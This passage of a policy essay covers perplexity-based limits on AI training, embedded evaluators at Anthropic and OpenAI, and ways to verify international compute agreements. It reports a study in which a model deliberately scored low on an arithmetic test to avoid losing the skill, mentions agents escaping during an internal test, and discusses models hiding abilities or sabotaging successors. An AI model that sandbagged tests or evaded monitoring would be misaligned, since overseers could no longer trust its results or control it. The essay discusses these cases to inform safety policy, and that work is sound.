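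A model that tripled the pace of progress would cross Anthropic's threshold but fall short of the fivefold increase in OpenAI's "Critical" level. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether three times as fast was "substantially" faster. The companies also need to know how fast research would have gone without the model, which nobody can observe.

A model may also recognise that it is taking a test and behave differently. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues at the evaluator Apollo Research gave models an arithmetic test. Some models came across a document saying that the developer would remove their knowledge of arithmetic if they scored above 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 99% of the questions correctly when it had reason to do well, but only 34% after reading the document. The experiment shows that a model can hold back, but it does not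 measure how often models do so in ordinary tests, because the researchers placed the document where the model would find it.

A high score is therefore good evidence that a model has an ability, but a low score is weak evidence that it lacks one. Testers can train a model further on the task to bring out hidden abilities, though this takes time and may not work. A limit based on tests would make the problem worse if a low score benefited both the model and its developer.

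Tests can also miss dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued this in November 2026 when he proposed a more general measure.

### How perplexity works

A language model predicts text one token at a time, giving each possible next token a probability. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. *Understanding perplexity in language model evaluation* gives the formula for N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

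perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short phrase probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2.

1. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386, 2.079 and 0.693, which add up to 4.852.
2. Dividing by four gives 1.213. This average is the model's *loss*.
3. Perplexity is e^1.213, or about 3.4.

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.4 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. Since a lower score means better prediction, a limit on capability would bar developers from training models that score below a certain number.

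OpenAI reports the loss on some of its own computer code that it keeps out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2.1 for that last model.

### What OpenAI proposed

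Pachocki (2026) made the proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November and published OpenAI's scores, even though competitors can use them to see where the company stands. He argued that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction of text, so perplexity is a general measure that works no matter how much of the research AI is doing. He expected further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but did not know what they would be. He also expected models to become more aware of being tested, and current ways of checking their behaviour to work less well.

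*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of the proposal. Developers would commit not to cross a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Further limits would follow. Developers would also agree on how to test such models and challenge the safety arguments for them before first use.

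Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued for continuing to build smarter AI but limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports the main points:

- The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.
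- A developer must show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.
- The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.
- Perplexity is OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" and could serve as the shared measure.

They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. They argued that shared rules would keep cautious developers from falling behind. They also said that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and that this had hurt its ability to compete.

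The essay does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it. In the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That fairly describes what OpenAI has promised so far, but it is less fair to the idea itself, because a standard number would make it much easier to set a limit later.

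### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal, offered to work on shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve. The curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

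Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three problems with using it as a limit. His main objection was that loss does not reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's published losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's internal index of general capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
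| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. For a rough sense of scale, GPT-4 scored 126 on a separate public index by Epoch AI, and more than three years later Claude Fable 5 scored 162.

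The other two objections in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) concern how companies would respond to a limit. A company could change its training methods to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, and would lose almost nothing by doing so. It could also put more effort into reinforcement learning (RL), which Kaplan considers more likely to produce a model that behaves in ways people didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of RL training environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

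Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic has already published figures on some related matters in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Kaplan suggested that his measures could work alongside the waiting period that Amodei had proposed. But he did not propose a number for a limit either, and models could also hold back in tests of their ability to evade monitoring.

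### Could perplexity still work?

Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity leaves out progress after pretraining. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), he also conceded that scores are hard to compare between companies, that they do not show what a model can do, and that nobody knows how low they can go. OpenAI does not appear to have answered Kaplan's objections in detail. In an interview published on 7 December, Pachocki repeated that "we must establish a stopping point", according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026).

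The problem of comparison is the easiest to fix. Each company measures its loss on its own private code, so outsiders can currently compare only how fast the losses fall. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130. Their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77, so a limit of 0.80 would stop only the second. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would stop an Anthropic model before an equally good OpenAI model. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead would correct this. Larsen and colleagues also think a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of test data.

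Cheating would be harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, and so would comply with any limit. An auditor would notice this trick, but might struggle to tell whether an unusual choice of training data was an attempt to cheat or a sensible decision.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence on how much a limit would slow progress. Among models with downloadable weights, capability scores at a constant perplexity rose 52% as fast as those of the best models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a perplexity limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress, and it would probably slow progress less than that because companies would shift their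 effort to later training.

OpenAI's history also shows that a limit's effect depends heavily on timing. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time. Scores have since fallen quickly, so a limit would have more effect in late 2026 than it would have had in 2024.

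Larsen and colleagues also warn that, while the limit was in force, companies' researchers would go on discovering better training methods, which rivals could steal or the company could use all at once when the limit ended. They still support a perplexity limit as one part of a slowdown, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. Their conclusion seems right. Perplexity is too narrow to be the only limit, but it captures something that compute doesn't measure, and a company would find a perplexity limit harder to reinterpret than a promise to be safe.

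### Common technical standards

The parties would all need to measure their chosen unit in the same way. OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts, to work on part of this problem. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* explains that Appia will write open specifications that turn international standards into practical criteria for assessing AI systems. Outside assessors could then check whether a model or its surrounding infrastructure and applications met a standard, and others could reuse the evidence.

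OpenAI also takes part in the AI committee of the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, and in a consortium led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It recommends that anyone publishing a test of a frontier model say which system they tested, what tools it could use, how they drew out its abilities, what resources they had, and how they checked the results. This advice overlaps with the guide that the international network of testing institutes finished in July 2026.

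So far, Appia has described plans rather than a finished way to measure dangerous capability. Companies that help write a standard have an interest in making it easy to meet, which is a reason to involve government institutes and independent researchers from the start.

### Who would set the limit?

Measurement experts cannot decide how much danger people should accept in return for a model's benefits, even if they can determine that its loss is 0.70. Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. But their immediate proposal was for AI companies to agree on limits among themselves. Altman has linked this proposal to the White House accord, whose signatories promised to develop common standards. Companies would again be setting their own limits, and a binding agreement could break antitrust law.

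A legislature has a better democratic claim to decide, and its limits would also apply to companies that did not want them. Amodei's proposed law would take this route. In the European Union, the AI Act already lets the European Commission amend its threshold of 10^25 without a new law. But crossing that threshold only brings extra duties and does not by itself forbid anyone to train a model.

No national law could bind developers in both the United States and China. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that Altman and Pachocki had earlier called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, so for now it is more realistic for Washington and Beijing each to adopt the same limit under their own laws. They would have to agree on the number and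 trust each other's measurements, but would not have to create an international body.

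## How compliance could be verified

A limit on AI does little good if nobody can check who is complying with it. Inside one country, an outside assessor can work in a developer's offices and watch how it trains and tests its models. Rival states are unlikely to allow each other such access, so each would have to judge the other's compliance by monitoring its chips, buildings and electricity use, and by relying on informants. Embedded evaluators started work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, but methods for checking a rival state are still mostly proposals in technical reports.

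### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators used to test finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also sabotage the training of its successor while only the company's own staff were using it. Apollo had an interest in the argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the escape of OpenAI's agents during an internal test supports it.

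Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that a team from METR had started work with access like an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it free access to their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

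METR published two assessments on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A second opinion from people who have seen the private data is valuable, especially when it differs from the company's.

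The other assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

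Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a fair reason, because a report that helped competitors speed up their research would work against a slowdown. But readers have to trust METR's judgement of ambiguous evidence they cannot see.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a separate job:

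- Apollo Research will investigate whether models secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run so far.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers to monitor and debug training.

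The terms are tighter than Anthropic's agreement with METR. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes them in unusual detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's | A handful of models, including their written reasoning, and selected tests and records. Transluce says this is not "employee-like" |
| Asking for more | Not public | OpenAI decides, and Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused |
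| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report but can publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redactions | Non-public information. METR can say whether its findings depend on it | Non-public information. Transluce can say whether the cuts affected its conclusions |
| Payment | None | None, though OpenAI pays for computing and workspace |
| Results by early December | Two assessments | None. The six weeks of access were only due to begin that month |

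The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious of these limits. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceiving its testers, the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the full findings, but Transluce could not publish them.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI. Apollo's terms, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), allow them to publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

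Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. Transluce's description of its access supports his argument. OpenAI calls the current arrangement a first phase, and Transluce expects broader and deeper access in early 2027, but the two have not settled the details.

### How independent are the evaluators?

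Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would probably bar people with such ties from conducting an audit.

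These are good reasons to doubt that METR could restrain Anthropic as a regulator restrains a bank, but weaker reasons to doubt METR's findings, since it has already published one that differed from Anthropic's account. The more basic problem is that few people outside the developers know how to assess a frontier model, and many of those who do have worked or socialised with the developers' staff.

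Accenture, a consultancy that Anthropic chose as an evaluator in September, has a different, financial conflict of interest. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up such work. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays for the evaluations directly and that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic agrees that a pooled fund or a government should pay instead, but neither source of funding exists yet.

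There are also no common standards for what embedded evaluators may see or must report. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that they "may not amount to much" without enough access, resources and influence on decisions. Even less has been defined for the auditors that companies promised to hire under the White House accord.

Evaluators embedded in AI companies could make a joint slowdown easier to trust. If METR had full access to both Anthropic and OpenAI, it could tell each company whether the other was staying below a shared limit, without revealing either company's methods. METR cannot yet do this, because its first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run.

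### The basic design for checking a state

Chinese officials would have little reason to take an American nonprofit's word about Anthropic, and a government that wanted to cheat could order its developers to lie to evaluators. Verification between states therefore starts with hardware. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed an influential design in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a language model:

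1. Governments track advanced chips from the factory, so that nobody can collect a large number in secret.
2. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory.
3. The developer records how it trained the model, including the data, settings and intermediate versions.
4. Inspectors examine a sample of chips and check that the developer's records explain the snapshots, partly by repeating pieces of the training.

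To see what the inspectors would be looking for, suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in training. In a hundred days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip would perform about 3.46 × 10^21 operations.

10^26 ÷ (3.46 × 10^21) ≈ 29,000 chips

A developer would need about 29,000 chips for 100 days to reach the compute threshold in California's SB 53. If a country declared a million chips and secretly used 29,000 of them for a forbidden run, inspectors who checked 100 at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one used in the run. This method works only for chips that the inspectors know about.

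The number of chips also depends on the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposed international agreements whose outright bans begin at between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. Reaching the lowest of these limits in 100 days would take about 290 chips, and reaching the highest would take about 290,000.

### Counting and tracking chips

Very few companies can make the parts for an advanced AI chip. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the processors, three companies make the high-speed memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few sites could therefore count new chips as they left the factory and follow them to a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with threats to humanity's survival, think this could work with today's supply chain, but they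 do not consider whether governments and companies would accept it.

Older chips are harder to find. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Investigators could probably trace many of the others, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for. If one owner had all of these, they would be enough for about 34 simultaneous runs of 10^26 operations.

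Once inspectors have found a chip, they need to know that it stays where it is. They can visit and set up cameras, or they can estimate its location by having a server send it a coded signal and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 kilometres of the server. The weak point is the secret digital key the chip uses to sign its reply. Someone who extracted the key could move the chip and answer from a different machine.

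American officials could try some of these methods before any treaty exists by using them to enforce export controls on AI chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes visits to data centres as an established method and remote video inspection, which is intrusive mainly during setup, as a relatively established one. Officials could learn how often such checks fail by using them on exported chips. But China objects to the controls, so it might not trust a method that Washington developed to enforce them.

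### Searching for hidden data centres

A cheating government would not declare the data centre it was using. Other states could look for undeclared data centres by satellite without the government's permission, because large data centres need cooling equipment that is unusual for buildings of their size. They could also look for a heavy electrical load that hardly changes between day and night, though this would require records from the local power company.

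The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates for sites of different sizes, along with the time each site would need for a training run, assuming the same speed per chip as before.

| H100-equivalent chips | Power | Visible cooling | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large plant | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 289 days | 29 days |
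| 1,000 | 1 MW | Units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 8 years | 289 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Little or none. The chips fit in a 12-metre container | 79 years | 8 years |

Satellites are good at detecting data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts. In the study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, software that classified satellite images found every data centre above that level and missed all four below it. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. A single site that could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days would use about 29 megawatts, so satellites should be able to detect it if nobody tried to hide it.

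A government could hide computing equipment underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to relying on finding secret buildings.

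### Inspecting and re-running the work

Inspectors could start visiting known data centres almost immediately if governments let them in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable" but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors also cannot tell from a chip count whether the chips are serving a chatbot or training a forbidden model.

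One solution is to account for how the chips' time is used. The data centre's operator declares each job, inspectors verify some of the declarations, and the operator shows that the unverified time is too short for a violation. For example, 50,000 chips provide 5 million chip-days in 100 days, and a forbidden run of 10^26 operations needs about 2.9 million. If inspectors can verify 3 million chip-days of permitted work, the remaining 2 million are not enough for that run. If they can verify only 1.5 million, the operator could have completed it in the remaining 3.5 million.

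To verify a job, inspectors repeat part of it and compare the result with the operator's records. Repeating the whole run might take as much computing as the original. Inspectors also need the developer's code and data, and a computer that both countries trust not to leak them. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". A cheater might also design code or data that passed the partial check while hiding what the chips had done.

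Another approach is to make training physically difficult. Chips that train a large model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions mostly send text. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of 128 chips but only slow ones between groups. The operator could then run a chatbot efficiently but could not easily combine the groups for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

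### Monitors in and around the chips

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three rely on hardware:

- Security features inside the chips record what the chips do. This gives the clearest view, but a country might suspect that its rival's manufacturer had left a hidden way in, and owners might have to replace chips that are not secure enough.
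- Devices attached to the network intercept the data that passes between chips and check whether it fits the declared job.
- Sensors measure power use and similar signals, so that inspectors can estimate how much work the chips did and compare it with what the operator declared.

Companies could add some versions of the second and third to existing hardware, which could be much cheaper than replacing it. At an illustrative price of $30,000 per chip, replacing 10 million chips would cost $300 billion.

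Scher and Thiergart favour a secure processor that sits beside each AI chip, compares the chip's memory with the declared job and might destroy the chip if someone tampers with it. In November 2024 they estimated that engineers making a serious effort could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten still described methods for monitoring known chips as proposals with important details missing.

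### Whistleblowers and spies

The other three methods in the RAND paper depend on people. Governments can interview staff, use their intelligence agencies, and protect and reward employees who report a violation. None of this requires new technology, and a whistleblower might reveal a site that no satellite had found.

Predicting how well these methods would work is much harder. Suppose 200 people know about a secret project and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is about 87%. With only 20 people, it falls to 18%. A government could choose a small, loyal team and threaten their families. As AI does more of the research, a secret project may also need fewer people.

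### What is ready

The table brings together the judgements of Baker and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, and Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Possible now | Governments must let foreign inspectors in |
| Tracking new chips | Feasible with today's supply chain | Does not find chips that are already missing |
| Satellites and power records | Useful now above about 10 MW | Small or deliberately hidden sites |
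| Re-running declared work | Needs more research and trusted computers | Secrets, and records designed to mislead |
| Limits on connections between chips | Minor changes to existing technology | Inspectors must have physical access |
| Monitors in or on the chips | Mostly needs years of development | Tampering by a well-funded state |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Possible now | Loyalty and fear |

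Scher and Thiergart argue that giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing verification technology. A country that admitted inspectors permanently and let them watch every chip would need few specialized devices. If monitoring left serious doubt, inspectors could insist that the operator switch the chips off, which is easy to verify but expensive for the owner. A basic system could therefore probably begin soon, but only between governments willing to accept much more intrusion than the United States or China has offered.

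### How likely must detection be?

Verification does not have to be perfect to deter cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma from the beginning, mutual restraint pays 3, racing alone 4 and a mutual race 1. Suppose that a state gets 4 if it cheats and nobody notices, but only 1 if the other side finds out and starts racing too. If *d* is the probability of detection, the expected payoff from cheating is:

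4(1 − *d*) + 1*d* = 4 − 3*d*

Complying pays 3, which is better when *d* is greater than one in three.

Two weak methods might together be enough to verify compliance. If each detected a fifth of violations independently of the other, together they would detect 36% (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). This is why Baker and colleagues recommend several layers of verification. But the same violation can evade more than one method. For example, satellites might miss a small team working in a tunnel, and its members might be too loyal to report it.

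The one-in-three result is also sensitive to the payoffs, as the table shows. Each row changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

| What changes | Detection needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | More than 33% |
| Secretly winning the race is worth 8 instead of 4 | More than 71% |
| Inspectors catch the cheat late, so it still gets 2 | More than 50% |
| They catch it so late that it still gets 3 | Even certain detection gives it no reason to comply |
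| One in ten honest states faces a false accusation and ends up with 1 | More than 40% |

Late detection is a particular problem for AI, because a finished model remains useful after inspectors close the data centre that trained it. False alarms are also a problem, because each false accusation could damage the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has 10,000 to 30,000 data centres using more than 0.1 megawatts. A test that wrongly flagged 1% of innocent sites would produce 100 to 300 false alarms.

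The calculation also assumes that the other state will respond once it has evidence. That state might ignore a small violation to save a trade deal, or be unable to prove the violation without exposing a spy. And a one-in-three chance of detection deters only a state that calculates carefully. If a reckless leader cheated anyway, inspectors would miss the violation two times out of three, and the result could be a catastrophe that this game leaves out.

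### Protecting secrets from inspectors

Inspectors who could see a developer's weights, code and training data could also steal them. The redactions in METR's report show how sensitive this information is even with a friendly American evaluator. Companies would be far less willing to give such access to inspectors from a rival country, such as a Chinese inspector at OpenAI or an American one at DeepSeek.

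The usual proposal for keeping an operator's work confidential is to have a machine do the checking and report to inspectors only whether the operator has complied. Some Nvidia chips already have a protected area where two parties can run code they have both approved without seeing each other's data. One country could use this to test another country's model and confirm that it is the one the developer trained. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to withstand a determined state. Limits on connections between chips avoid the confidentiality problem because inspectors never need to see what the chips are computing.

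Baker and colleagues worry about the power a monitoring system would give to whoever ran it. They propose monitoring only projects that use thousands of chips for months, and requiring several parties to approve any action against a violator. These protections are sensible, but a violator could avoid monitoring by making its projects smaller.

### Small and scattered runs

Developers are learning to train one model across several distant data centres. Someone violating an agreement could therefore divide the 29,000 chips in the earlier calculation among six sites with fewer than 5,000 each. Each site would use about 5 megawatts, half the level at which satellites can reliably detect a data centre.

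Tracking chips from the factory helps here because it works however many buildings they end up in. Governments could also monitor smaller sites. One proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten discuss would cover any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. This would close much of the gap, but inspectors would have to deal with many more companies, universities and hospitals that had no intention of training a dangerous model. Lowering the limit further would raise the costs.

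### Published weights and better algorithms

If a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can train the model further without repeating the expensive initial training. The same proposal would ban such additional training above 10^23 operations, but 29 chips could perform that many in 100 days, and no satellite could find so few chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a secure data centre and monitoring every copy of the model there, which works only until the weights are published. An agreement would therefore have to require tests of open models before their release.

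Better algorithms cause the same problem more slowly. If the computing power needed fell by two-thirds a year, as in the earlier example, a run that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 3,200 in two years. A hidden site of that size would use about 3 megawatts. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and the sites they were looking for would become harder to find.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines the more drastic response of restricting research that makes training cheaper. Inspectors would review training runs on monitored chips for forbidden new methods and check the training data. Software would also scan users' prompts and AI systems' outputs for banned research. Violators would have good reason to use monitored chips, because those would be the main supply of computing power.

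This surveillance might slow progress in algorithms, but it would mean scanning the private work of millions of people who were not building AI. It would also fail if researchers used unmonitored chips, or thought of a better method and wrote it down. Such surveillance would be hard to justify unless the danger were much clearer than it is now.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Altman has suggested as a model for AI, keeps accounts of declared nuclear material and checks them with inspections, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. Much of this has an equivalent in AI. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are difficult to make and come from a few known places, so inspectors can count them and ask where any missing ones went. Refusing to admit inspectors can also count as evidence of a violation, as it does in nuclear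 agreements.

The comparison with arms control is weaker when inspectors have to decide what they have found. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons that came through the casing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent measurement. Experts cannot yet examine a model's internal workings and agree on whether it is dangerous.

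Chips also have far more ordinary uses than highly enriched uranium. The same hardware can train a model that designs weapons one day and translate hospital records the next, with only a change of software. Anyone who steals a model's weights can make unlimited copies, which is not possible with a stolen bomb. AI inspectors could therefore borrow the IAEA's methods for counting equipment, but they would need new ones for judging how people use it.

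Nuclear history suggests that political attitudes can change quickly. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, after which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on arms control despite their rivalry. If an AI disaster had a similar effect, governments would have to rely on verification methods that engineers had already built and tested. This is a strong reason to fund trials before there is an agreement to verify.
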